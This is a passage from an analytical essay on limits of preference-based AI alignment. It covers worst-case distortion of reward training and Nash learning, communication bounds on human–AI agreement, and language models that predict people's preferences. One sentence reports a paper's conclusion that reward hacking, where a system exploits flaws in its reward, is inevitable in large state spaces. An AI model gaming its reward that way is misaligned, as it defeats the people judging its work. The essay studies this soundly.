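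Mistakes help here because people make fewer of them when they care more. If a developer with very reliable labels flipped a fifth of them at random, A would still win, because the flips would affect strong and weak preferences equally. The model also treats every mistake as a sign of indifference, so a labeller who makes mistakes because they are tired loses influence as if they didn't care.

### A loss that more labels cannot remove

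Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare a developer can lose this way in the worst case. In their model, each person can assign any value between 0 and 1 to each of m responses to a single prompt. They measure the distortion of the trained policy when the developer has unlimited labels. The policy may be a lottery over responses.

If the curve linking values to choices were a straight line, each response's win rate would depend only on average values, and the developer could find the best response. The real curve is nearly straight for small differences in value but flattens for large ones, so someone who cares ten times as much moves the win rate by less than ten times as much.

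Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct a case that no developer can solve. Suppose beta is 5 and there are 1,000 responses. 19.9 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The average value is then 0.20 for the special response and 0.08 for each of the others.

When the special response is compared with another, the fifth of people who love it almost always pick it and the rest pick it 38 percent of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. Two ordinary responses also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. Every label is therefore a fair coin toss, and the data would look the same if any of the other 999 responses were the special one. The developer can only guess which response is special, and will nearly always end up with 0.08 when 0.20 was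 possible.

That is a distortion of about 2.5. Making the majority's values smaller and the list of responses longer pushes it up towards

(beta/2) × (1 + e^−beta) / (1 − e^−beta).

No method can guarantee less distortion than this from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick the worst possible response over the best about 1 percent of the time, which corresponds to a beta of 4.6 and a minimum distortion of 2.34. They consider this figure quite reasonable for a worst-case guarantee. The bound doesn't grow with the number of responses, unlike the classical bounds for rankings.

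*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the bound also holds if the developer chooses each pair after seeing all the earlier labels, because the next label is still a coin toss. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a company or its users count the labels.

### Nash learning reaches the minimum

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion.

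The proof encloses the curve between straight lines. Let beta be 5 again, and suppose someone values response y at u and response z at v. His probability of picking y is then at most

1/2 + 1.25u − 0.49v.

The number 1.25 is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, and 0.49 is the average slope from that point to the largest possible difference. Averaging over everyone gives the same inequality for average values. Since the Nash lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy, 1.25 times its average value is at least 0.49 times the best average value. The distortion is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or 2.53 when calculated with the unrounded slopes.

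Standard reward training gives a weaker guarantee. If the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, the fitted scores rank responses by the share of their comparisons that they win. With no penalty for departing from the original model, training then selects the response with the largest share. That response may have been compared with the best one too rarely to affect the result, so the proof compares each of them with the average opponent. This uses the inequality twice and squares the bound.

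| beta | Chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one | Distortion guaranteed by Nash learning | Distortion guaranteed by reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | between 8.0 and 25 |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 10 | between 17.7 and 100 |

Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model on labels without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as reward training in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues also apply their bounds to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare the responses of two anonymous models. The leaderboard fits its scores the way reward training does, so in the worst case a lower-ranked model could be several times as useful to the average user as the top one.

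### Staying close to the original model

Gölz and colleagues treat the usual penalty for drifting from the original model as a limit on how far the policy may move, and compare the trained policy with the best policy within that limit. With this limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with beta.

For example, let beta be 10 and suppose there are three responses. Out of every 2,200 people, 2,199 value response 1 at 0.1, response 2 at 0 and response 3 at 1. The remaining person values response 2 at 1 and the others at 0. On average, response 1 is worth about 220 times as much as response 2.

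Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involving response 1 or 2 are against response 3, and that both almost always lose. Response 1 wins 0.035 percent of the time, while response 2 wins 0.050 percent because the few people who like response 2 pick it every time. The reward model therefore scores response 2 higher than response 1. This would be harmless if the trained model could give response 3, which has the highest score of all. But the original model hardly ever produces response 3, and the limit stops training from making it common, so training favors response 2 over response 1.

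Nash learning would choose response 1, which wins 73 percent of its direct comparisons with response 2, but it needs some of those comparisons in its data. In this example, response 3 appears about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, so only about one label in 240 million compares responses 1 and 2. Collecting more labels would eventually supply enough of these comparisons, though asking people about that pair directly would be much faster.

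In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) replied that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model produces. They analyse reward training with clipping, in which the developer caps the fitted scores before training the policy. Let B be an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the original model. For a representative range of limits on drift, the distortion is of order beta × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the original model generates both responses in every comparison, the distortion is of order beta, which is within a constant factor of the minimum.

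The two papers are consistent. Gölz and colleagues relied on a large mismatch and left open what happens without one. Oko and colleagues settle that case for clipped scores and unlimited labels, though the unavoidable minimum still applies to their result. The mismatch in the earlier proof is so large that, with beta at 10, the original model produces response 3 with a probability below e^−44,000.

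*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That seems right when a developer collects labels on its own model's responses, but it is less reassuring when the developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses. Differences in probability multiply from word to word, so B could plausibly reach the hundreds for long responses. The guarantee would then be very weak, even if the actual loss were small. Gölz and colleagues also prove that standard reward training can have unlimited distortion at any beta if the developer pairs responses in a correlated way instead of sampling them independently.

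### When disagreement is symmetric

A developer can avoid the lower bound by making an assumption about how people disagree. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) first show how reward training treats people with strong preferences, assuming that values are linear in known features and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of picking the first response. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and 0.0099 for someone who is 99 percent sure, so a person who cares twice as much has less than twice the influence.

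Their remedy assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. For every group that likes a response more than average by some amount, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. In every pair, the response with the higher average value then wins more than half the time, so the developer can ignore the size of each majority and choose the scores that correctly predict the most labels. Standard training also fits the scores to the size of each majority. When people differ, a single set of scores generally can't match those sizes, and trying to match them can put responses in the wrong order.

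The sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. According to Aouad and colleagues, the error of the best comparably general earlier methods shrinks with the K-th root, where K is the number of features. With 30 features, halving that error would take about a billion times as many labels. In a simulation with artificial personas calibrated to real users, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preference on 8 percent of pairs, compared with 12 percent for standard training. The simulation did not require preferences to be symmetric.

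Still, the sign estimator cannot help when a minority with strong preferences opposes a majority with weak ones. In the example with responses A and B, 60 percent of people slightly favour A and 40 percent are strongly against it, so the preferences aren't symmetric. At a beta of 20, the sign estimator also chooses A. With only two responses, it always gives the same result as standard training, because both pick the response that wins more often.

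### Several answers from the same person

Asking each person more than one question can reveal differences that can't be seen in single labels. In the case with 1,000 responses, suppose that everyone compares the special response with two others and that each person's mistakes are independent of each other. The special response then stands out, because about 31 percent of people choose it both times, while an ordinary response wins both of two comparisons with other ordinary ones 25 percent of the time.

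But 31 percent also reject it both times. Two answers from each person show that the special response is divisive, but not whether a fifth of people love it or a fifth hate it. With a third answer, the trainer can tell which, because about 24 percent choose it all three times and 19 percent reject it all three times. The shares differ because its admirers are more consistent than its opponents.

Neither reward training nor Nash learning uses this information, since both depend only on how often each response beats each other one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to them, however many comparisons each person makes. The bound holds for any method that gives at most a 1/m chance to a response that loses to every other response. If the majority cared very slightly more, the special response would narrowly lose to every other one and still be worth more than twice as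 much on average. Such a method would then give it at most a 1/m chance, even though the rule sounds sensible for a voting system.

With enough answers from one person, the developer can estimate how much that person prefers each response to the others. As *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) explains, comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The developer can choose a shared policy without knowing this amount, since adding it to all of one person's rewards does not change which response has the highest total across people.

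However, the number of answers needed can be impractically large. If beta is 20, someone who values A more than B by 0.5 picks B about once in 22,000 tries. The developer could not learn whether the difference was 0.5 or 1 by repeating the question, so he would need to find responses valued between A and B and compare those. He may also learn nothing from asking again if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

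Knowing which labels came from the same person is also useful if values are linear in known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer who knows everyone's weights on those features can maximize welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses. A developer who knows only the average weights can't enforce such a limit, because they can't tell who would lose.

### Different responses for known groups

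A developer may also know something about users without tracking their labels. For instance, accounts have settings and custom instructions, which the assistant can use to respond differently to different groups. In the example with A and B, giving each group its favourite produces an average value of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the best shared response.

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning on each one separately. But a user might be both a parent and a coffee expert, and he can get only one lottery over responses. Treating every combination of groups as a new group could turn ten groups into over a thousand separate problems. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps one lottery for each group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries of the groups he belongs to, and uses his one label to update all of those groups' lotteries.

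With enough labels, all groups at once get the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, each measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so a group with 1 percent of users needs about 100 times as many labels in total as the whole population.

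The guarantee improves when people in a group agree. Brodkey and colleagues compare the group's best shared policy with what its members would get if each had his favourite response. At a beta of 5, the welfare lost is at most 1.53 times the gap between the two. If everyone in the A and B example is treated as one group, individual favourites are worth 0.76 on average and the best shared response is worth 0.70. The gap is 0.06, so the loss is at most about 0.09 and the distortion at most 1.15. This bound also applies to ordinary Nash learning, so its distortion can be far below 2.53 when disagreement reduces welfare only slightly.

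Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person in the training sample, then measured welfare on held-out ratings. For the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which trained one policy for the whole population. Choosing the coffees uniformly at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left some group worse off than no training would have.

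The result is encouraging, but the test was small. Brodkey and colleagues chose the six groups themselves after looking at a reserved part of the data, and the main test assumed error-free labels, a case for which their theorem gives no guarantee. A second test used a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", with the model playing sixteen personas, and gave figures of 1.07 and 1.36. The benefit depends on the groups predicting what people like. If they don't, the minimum distortion is the same as before.

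### A different one-bit question

More labels of the same kind reduce sampling error, but they can't provide information that the choice probabilities don't contain. In the case with 1,000 responses, the limit comes from the kind of question asked rather than the number of bits. Gölz and colleagues observe that a developer could find the best response if the probability of some answer rose linearly with people's values.

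The random vote in the previous section works on this principle, and so does a question with a random threshold. The developer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and asks a person whether they value a response at more than that number. Someone who values the response at 0.3 says yes 30 percent of the time, so the share of people who say yes estimates the average value.

Suppose a million people each answer one threshold question, so that each response gets 1,000 answers. The special response gets about 200 yeses, and each of the others gets about 80, give or take 9, so the developer can easily tell which one is best. If each person answered one comparison instead, they would still send one bit each, but the developer would learn nothing.

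Like the random vote, though, the threshold question requires people to know their values as numbers and to all use the scale in the same way. It is also easy to manipulate, since anyone who wants a response to win can say yes whatever the threshold. A developer could use comparisons, which are easy to collect, for most pairs, and thresholds or ratings for pairs where a small group might care far more than everyone else. Comparisons alone won't always identify those pairs, so the developer would have to ask some people how much they care even about responses that seem evenly matched.

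## Bounds on agreement between people and AI systems

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, applies communication complexity to alignment more directly than the auction and voting literature does. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi models alignment as a conversation that continues until people and AI systems expect nearly the same result on every objective, and studies how much they must communicate to get there. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, even for agents with unlimited computing power. The paper puts this impossibility result first, whereas an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), examined when capable AI agents can efficiently align with people.

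### Why people with a common prior end up agreeing

The framework builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior over the possible states of the world, and each then receives private information. If their resulting expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, those expectations must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both expectations, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

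The proof starts from the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. In every state in that set, person 1's expectation must be q₁, or q₁ would not be common knowledge. His average expectation over the set is therefore also q₁. By the same argument, person 2's average is q₂. Both are averages of the same quantity over the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

A conversation can bring this about. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and an AI system's answer is harmful in states 1 and 4. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Person 2 can tell only whether it is state 4. The true state is 1.

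Person 1 says the chance of harm is 1/2. Person 2 learns nothing from this, because Person 1 would have said 1/2 in any state. She replies 1/3, which rules out state 4, where she would have been certain of harm. Person 1 says 1/2 again. This time she learns that the state is not 3, because in state 3 he would now have said 0. Person 2 concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and changes her estimate to 1/2.

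Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such conversations can be short. On the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring two people's expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however many states there are. With ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. The proof uses the square of each person's expectation, averaged over all states. After each message, the listener's average square is at least as large as the speaker's, and it is larger by at least δε² if their expectations still differ by more than ε with probability δ or more. The listener speaks next, so these increases add up, and they must stop because the average square can't exceed 1.

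### Many tasks and no common prior

Nayebi extends this to N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M tasks. Each task j has D possible states and an objective fⱼ that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The objectives might be helpfulness, honesty and privacy, the states might be possible prompts and transcripts, and the messages might be ratings or safety flags. Agents may start with different priors. They have reached agreement when, for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

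Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is what agent i expects the score to be after the conversation.

The main upper bound is that agents can reach agreement with a number of messages of order

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The first term is the number of messages agents need to reach a common prior. Agents pass their expectations along a network that connects everybody. Nayebi argues that while they disagree, someone receives a surprising message within about N transmissions and rules out some states. With D states, each agent can do this fewer than D times, so N agents do it fewer than N·D times in total, and the process takes about N²·D messages per task. By then their beliefs are compatible with a common prior.

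The second term comes from Aaronson's result for many agents, in which agreement takes about N·g²/(δε)² messages, where g is the number of links between the two most distant agents. In a ring, g is about N, so the number of messages grows as N³. Making all the pairs agree at once requires dividing δ by N², which multiplies the number by N⁴. Spreading the allowed failures over M tasks multiplies it by M², and doing all M tasks multiplies it by another M. For 100 agents and ten tasks, with ε and δ at 0.1, this term is 10²¹ messages, so the bound shows that agreement is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical way to reach it.

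The first step also seems to need an extra assumption. Suppose two people have no private information about whether an answer is harmful, and one starts with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.7. Hearing each other's probabilities doesn't help either of them rule out a state, so they will stay 0.4 apart however long they talk. The theorem as stated doesn't exclude this case, so it is safer to apply it where people's combined information is enough to identify the state, since they will then agree whatever their priors were.

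### Testing the lower bound with a hub

The lower bound is the more important claim, because Nayebi states it for every possible protocol. For some objectives and priors, agreement takes at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

Nayebi's extended version of July 2025 proves this with a function that adds up people's private numbers. The argument works for two people, who each hold a number between 0 and 1 and have to estimate the other's. The gap between their expectations of the sum equals the difference between their estimation errors. The errors are independent given the messages, so the difference is reliably small only if both errors are. The messages must therefore specify both numbers to within about ε, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits. The proof then counts these bits once for each pair of agents and each task.

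Adding up the pairs is the weak point, because one message can help many pairs agree at once. Suppose a million people each hold such a number and must agree on the total to within 0.01. Each person sends a hub their number, rounded to the nearest hundred-millionth, which takes 27 bits. The rounding errors add up to at most 0.005. The hub sends everyone the total of the rounded numbers, which takes 47 bits. Everyone then knows the true total is within 0.005 of the announced one, so even without a common prior, no two people's expectations can differ by more than 0.01.

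| How a million people agree on the sum | Total bits |
|---|---|
| log₂(1/ε) bits for each of the 500 billion pairs, as in the proof | about 3.3 trillion |
| Reports to a hub, which returns the total | 74 million |
| Everyone hears every report | 27 million |

In general, the hub needs on the order of N·log(N/ε) bits. The framework requires a score between 0 and 1, and dividing the sum by N to meet this requirement makes the task even easier. If the numbers are independent and everyone knows they are uniformly distributed, a million people's expectations of the average differ by at most one millionth before they communicate.

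A central computer isn't essential either. People could pass a running total along the network that Nayebi's algorithm uses, each adding their number, and then pass the result back. Aaronson's formula covers every function, provided that people share a prior. In a network with a hub, the most distant agents are only two links apart, so by this formula the number of messages needed for each pair to agree grows in proportion to N.

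Neither the published paper nor the July 2025 proof addresses this objection. In the published model, agents broadcast their messages, which makes the sum even easier to compute. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi still said the required communication grows with the number of pairs. The N² count is right if every pair must resolve its own difference over a private channel and neither member can use anything learned elsewhere. That is a strange restriction for AI development, where a developer normally collects everyone's data in one place. The proposition needs only one hard function, so it might still be true because of some other function, but the sum doesn't establish it.

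### The number of objectives and of states

The factor M is better justified. If each objective depends on separate private information, people have to report on each one. But the number of bits exchanged grows only in proportion to M. With 1,000 objectives like the sum, the million people and the hub would exchange 74,000 bits per person, or about nine kilobytes.

Nayebi reaches intractability by letting M grow as large as D, with a separate objective for every state. The number of objectives can then easily reach a billion, as with interacting rules of conduct. If all the objectives depend on a few shared features, people can again report weights on those features instead. The paper's advice to agree on a small set of values therefore makes sense when values are numerous and unrelated, but a long list of values does not by itself make alignment intractable.

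Another bound, of order M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits, depends on D itself and on ν, which measures how far apart the priors are. It applies to agents who first construct a common prior by a particular method, and whose messages are never much likelier in one state than in another. The second condition rules out statements such as "it isn't state 4", which could never be sent in state 4. If people may make such statements, and their combined information identifies the state, each person needs at most log₂ D bits to tell a hub what they know, or 30 bits for a billion states.

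For two agents who must imitate ideal reasoners by sampling each other's beliefs, Nayebi calculates an upper bound on computational steps that is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, even with very loose tolerances. This is only an upper bound for one protocol, so agents may need far fewer steps. Protocols of this type also have a lower bound. If two priors differ only over a very rare state, the agents must keep sampling at random until they find that state, which takes about a million samples for a one-in-a-million event.

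Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough state space. Nayebi therefore recommends searching deliberately for dangerous cases instead of trying to cover all cases evenly. This seems right, and a developer who can construct such cases doesn't have to rely on random sampling.

### Whether alignment requires agreement

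Nayebi defends the idealized setting by arguing that anything hard for perfectly rational, honest agents will be at least as hard in practice. This is sound for a lower bound as long as people in practice have to solve the same problem, but often they don't.

In the framework, each objective gives a state one score, the same for everyone, and people differ because they know or believe different things. A user who likes blunt replies and one who likes gentle replies may agree completely about what each of them wants. A developer can answer each user in the style that user likes, or choose the shared policy with the highest welfare, even though their tastes still differ. An assistant that answers each user separately only has to understand each user, which involves at most N user-assistant pairs.

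Agreement on an expected value can also hide important differences. An answer that is always mildly unhelpful and one that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous can have the same expected score. Nayebi points out that people can choose an objective that measures rare events or records whether a certain action is best. This makes the framework flexible, but someone still has to choose the right objectives before the conversation starts.

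People can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip and want to know whether the coins match. Both put the chance at 1/2, so under a protocol that exchanges only expectations, they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. They could settle the question by each reporting their own result, which takes two bits in total.

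*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this loss can be when two people share the same goal and send messages before someone acts. If the best protocol needs c bits, the two may agree immediately on an action whose value is only 2^(−c/2). For example, suppose each person sees only their own ten coin flips, and the reward is 1 for naming exactly which positions match and 0 otherwise. Before they talk, all 1,024 answers look equally good to both people, so they can agree on any of them and expect a reward of about 0.001, though exchanging twenty bits would earn the full reward.

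Continuing until the agreed action will never change again guarantees at least 2^(−c/2), but the number of steps this takes can be proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, it could take on the order of a million steps, even though a person could report his observation in full with 20 bits.

### Cheaper protocols

In 2025, Natalie Collina and colleagues developed agreement protocols that need no common prior and are practical to compute. Later work by Collina and others shows that agreement leads to good decisions under a condition called weak learnability. Roughly, whenever the pooled information would improve a prediction, at least one person's own information must improve it a little. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because neither coin helps without the other.

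Bedaywi and colleagues drop the goal of agreement and look for a short protocol that leads to a good action. Such a protocol may exist but be hard to find. Even when one bit from one person is enough, there are a huge number of ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each observation. Their algorithm sorts each person's observations into a few categories, chosen so that the average reward of every action barely changes on any rectangle of observations. Short protocols divide observations into rectangles, so they work nearly as well with the categories as with the original observations. Each person then reports only the category of their observation.

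If some protocol of c bits achieves a given reward, this method comes within ε of that reward using on the order of 2^c × min(m, 2^c)/ε² bits, where m is the number of possible actions. For c = 3, at least eight actions and ε = 0.1, this is 6,400 bits, ignoring constants. The number of bits doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it grows exponentially with c. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, some such growth is unavoidable for efficient algorithms that must find perfect protocols. They also show that weak learnability implies that a fixed number of bits is enough, so their method covers those cases too.

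The algorithm suits a doctor and a diagnostic model that have different evidence about a patient and share the goal of her recovery. But it needs an explicit list of possible observations and their probabilities, and its running time grows with the length of that list, so a billion possible observations would be a serious obstacle. It also assumes that both parties assign the same value to each outcome, which is not true of users who want different things from one system.

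## Predicting preferences instead of asking for them

A communication lower bound sets a minimum for how much information people must send to a centre, given what the centre does not already know. A centre that can predict preferences, from people's past behaviour or with a language model, may therefore need to ask for less. The reduction depends on how much uncertainty the predictions remove. Wrong predictions can do harm if nobody checks them.

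### A good prior and a bad one

Suppose an assistant has 1,024 candidate answers to a question, and each user has one favourite. Naming that favourite takes ten bits. If a model can guess it correctly for 90 percent of users, the assistant can show the guess first, and the user sends one bit to accept or reject it. The 10 percent who reject it send ten more bits to name their favourite, so the average is two bits per user.

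According to Claude Shannon's information theory, any method that always finds the favourite needs at least about 1.5 bits on average here, if the other answers are all equally likely. This minimum, called the entropy of the prior, measures the centre's remaining uncertainty and is zero if the centre already knows the answer.

If the guess is right for only 5 percent of users, the same protocol averages 10.5 bits, half a bit more than with no model, and everyone still gets the right answer. The bad prior does far more harm if the assistant skips the question and gives everyone its guess. That takes no communication, but 95 percent of users get the wrong answer, and the assistant receives no message that would reveal the mistake.

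A model learns its prior from people's purchases, posts and survey answers, which the bounds don't count as communication. Prediction thus partly replaces new messages with old ones, many of them from other people.

### Priors that do not help

Having a prior doesn't guarantee a short protocol. Nisan and Segal prove that for some priors, dividing items well still takes exponential communication on average (Proposition 13). In the hard case, people again have private lists of ways to divide the items, and the centre knows for certain that one division is on everybody's list. It also knows how likely every combination of lists is, but not which division they share. For N people and L items, achieving noticeably more than 1/N of the best expected welfare takes an expected number of bits of at least

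c × e^(L / 2N²) / N⁵,

where c is a fixed constant. Selling everything as one bundle already achieves 1/N.

The proof converts a worst-case bound into an average-case one. If every prior had a short protocol, then by the minimax theorem of game theory, some random mixture of short protocols would work for every combination of lists. The worst-case bound rules this out because it also covers protocols that make random choices and sometimes fail. So at least one prior has no short protocol.

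In this prior, one person's list may contain clues about another's. Proposition 14 shows that even when two people's valuations are independent, getting 99.5 percent of the best expected welfare can take exponential communication. This bound is weaker, at about 12,000 bits for 30 items, multiplied by an unknown constant.

Nisan and Segal do not claim that these priors are realistic. But their result means that a developer with a lot of data about people can't conclude that little communication is needed unless the data leave little doubt about which outcome is best.

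### Elicitation as a learning problem

Auction designers treated preferences as something to learn long before language models. In query learning, a branch of computer science, an algorithm identifies an unknown function by asking questions about it. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes how two 2004 papers, one by Avrim Blum and others and one by Lahaie and Parkes, applied this to auctions, where the unknown function gives a bidder's value for each bundle of items. Asking what a bundle is worth reveals the function's value for that bundle. Quoting prices and asking which bundle the bidder would buy tests a guess about the whole function, because a choice that the guess didn't predict shows that the guess is wrong.

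The algorithm keeps a list of bundles and their values, and predicts that any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. Suppose a bidder would pay $300 for a tablet with its pencil and nothing for either alone. The list starts empty. When everything is offered for free, she requests the tablet, the pencil and headphones, and reports that they are worth $300 together. The algorithm then removes one item at a time and has her value what is left. The bundle is still worth $300 without the headphones, so the algorithm drops them. It is worth nothing without the pencil or without the tablet, so the algorithm keeps both and adds them to its list as a $300 bundle.

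If k bundles are enough to describe a valuation over L items, the algorithm needs at most k questions about prices and k × L about values. With ten bundles and 30 items, that is 310 questions, compared with a billion numbers for a full report. The lower bounds still hold, because describing some valuations takes tens of millions of bundles. The algorithm also starts with no prior, whereas a language model can predict that people who want a tablet often want the pencil too.

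### Language models that answer for bidders and students

Huang and colleagues gave each bidder a language-model proxy, which questioned the bidder and then submitted a list of bundles to the auction. They tested several versions in auctions of six items, such as donated Apple devices or jars of jam.

| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Query-learning algorithm | about 10 |
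| Language model asking the same kinds of questions | about 10 |
| The same, but also guessing the value of every bundle it has not asked about | 4 |
| The same, plus one open question in plain English | 2 |

Huang and colleagues summarize this as "five times fewer queries". The second row shows that the language model gained nothing by choosing which questions to ask. The saving came from its guesses about the other bundles, which amount to a prior, and from the open question. But an open answer can contain many more bits than a price, so the saving in bits may be less than fivefold. The advantage disappears when the aim is to learn a valuation exactly. A hybrid that started with the language model and then switched to the classical algorithm needed about ten more interactions than the classical algorithm alone.

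The main weakness is that the 27 bidders were simulated, and the same model, GPT-4o mini, played both the bidders and their proxies. Each proxy was predicting the answers of another copy of the same model, so its prior was probably much better than it would be for a real person. Huang and colleagues found that a Google model assigned similar values when given the same descriptions of bidders, but that doesn't show that either model's values match people's.

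Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, studied students choosing five courses. Some business schools use a system called Course Match, which asks students to enter values for single courses and for pairs in a form. Students often make mistakes when filling it in. Soumalias and colleagues let each student add one free-text description of what they want. A language model reads it and answers about 300 comparisons between schedules on the student's behalf, and the system uses these answers to correct its estimate of the student's values.

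With the 300 machine answers, students' schedules were worth 19.3 percent more to them than schedules based on the form alone. When students instead answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2 percent. The machine answers all come from one text, so they add no information about a student beyond that text and the language model's general knowledge, but they put that information in a form the system can use.

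These students were simulated too. A language model wrote each description from a list of the student's true values, including which courses went well together, so the descriptions were probably more complete than real students would write. Course places were unlimited, so students never competed for them, and the experiment tested only how well the system learned each student's preferences.

The method depends on how often the proxy answers correctly, which was about 72 percent of the time. Soumalias and colleagues also tested artificial proxies whose accuracy they set. At 65 percent accuracy the gain was 18 percent, and at 60 percent it was 4 percent. At 55 percent, slightly better than chance, students were 14 percent worse off than with the form alone.

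### How well models predict one person

Whether this would work outside a simulation depends on how well models predict real individuals. The most encouraging result comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a language-model agent of each person. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the agents reproduced people's survey answers about 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Agents given only demographic information reached about 70 percent.

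But a model can score well on such measures without knowing anything about the person. If nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always predicts 4.5 is off by only half a point for nearly everyone. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore compared predictions made with different amounts of information about each person. They ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered over 500 questions, and asked a language model to predict each person's new answers. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others, and 1 is perfect.

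| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers helped the model rank people, but hardly improved its accuracy.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, asked whether the rest is random. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. When the same people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 percent of the variance in these deviations persisted. The language model's predictions explained 5 percent of the variance. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this part. In all four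 of their datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

If the deviations follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that one real answer supplies about 0.68 bits of information about a person's stable view on a question. That is about ten times as much as the model's prediction, which supplies about 0.07 bits.

Other tests from 2026 mostly agree:

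- *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a simple lookup of how people with the same demographics answer. None beat the lookup on an American survey, and on an international survey of values they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate.
- *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found no consistent benefit from interviews. They lowered accuracy from 43 to 40 percent in a group of 20 people and raised it from 37 to 40 percent in a group of 26.
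- *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models stayed close to population averages when they predicted personality scores, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

Ahn and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones may do better. A simple regression on the same records explained 15 percent of the variance in deviations, three times as much as the language model, so there is room for improvement. However, the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the same question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where a model trained on survey data filled in missing answers well but did worse on questions that nobody had been asked. Training on people's answers doesn't always help. Ahn and colleagues examined two models with this training, and both recovered less of the question-specific part than the same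 models without it.

A developer choosing a shared policy needs only the average value of each alternative, and language models predict averages better than individual answers. But Peng and colleagues calculate that the model's average answer was only about as accurate as the average of ten real people. A developer with ten candidate policies could easily do better by asking a hundred users. But asking even ten people about each of a billion policies is impossible, so predictions could be useful for drawing up a shortlist.

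### Whether better prediction favours the centre

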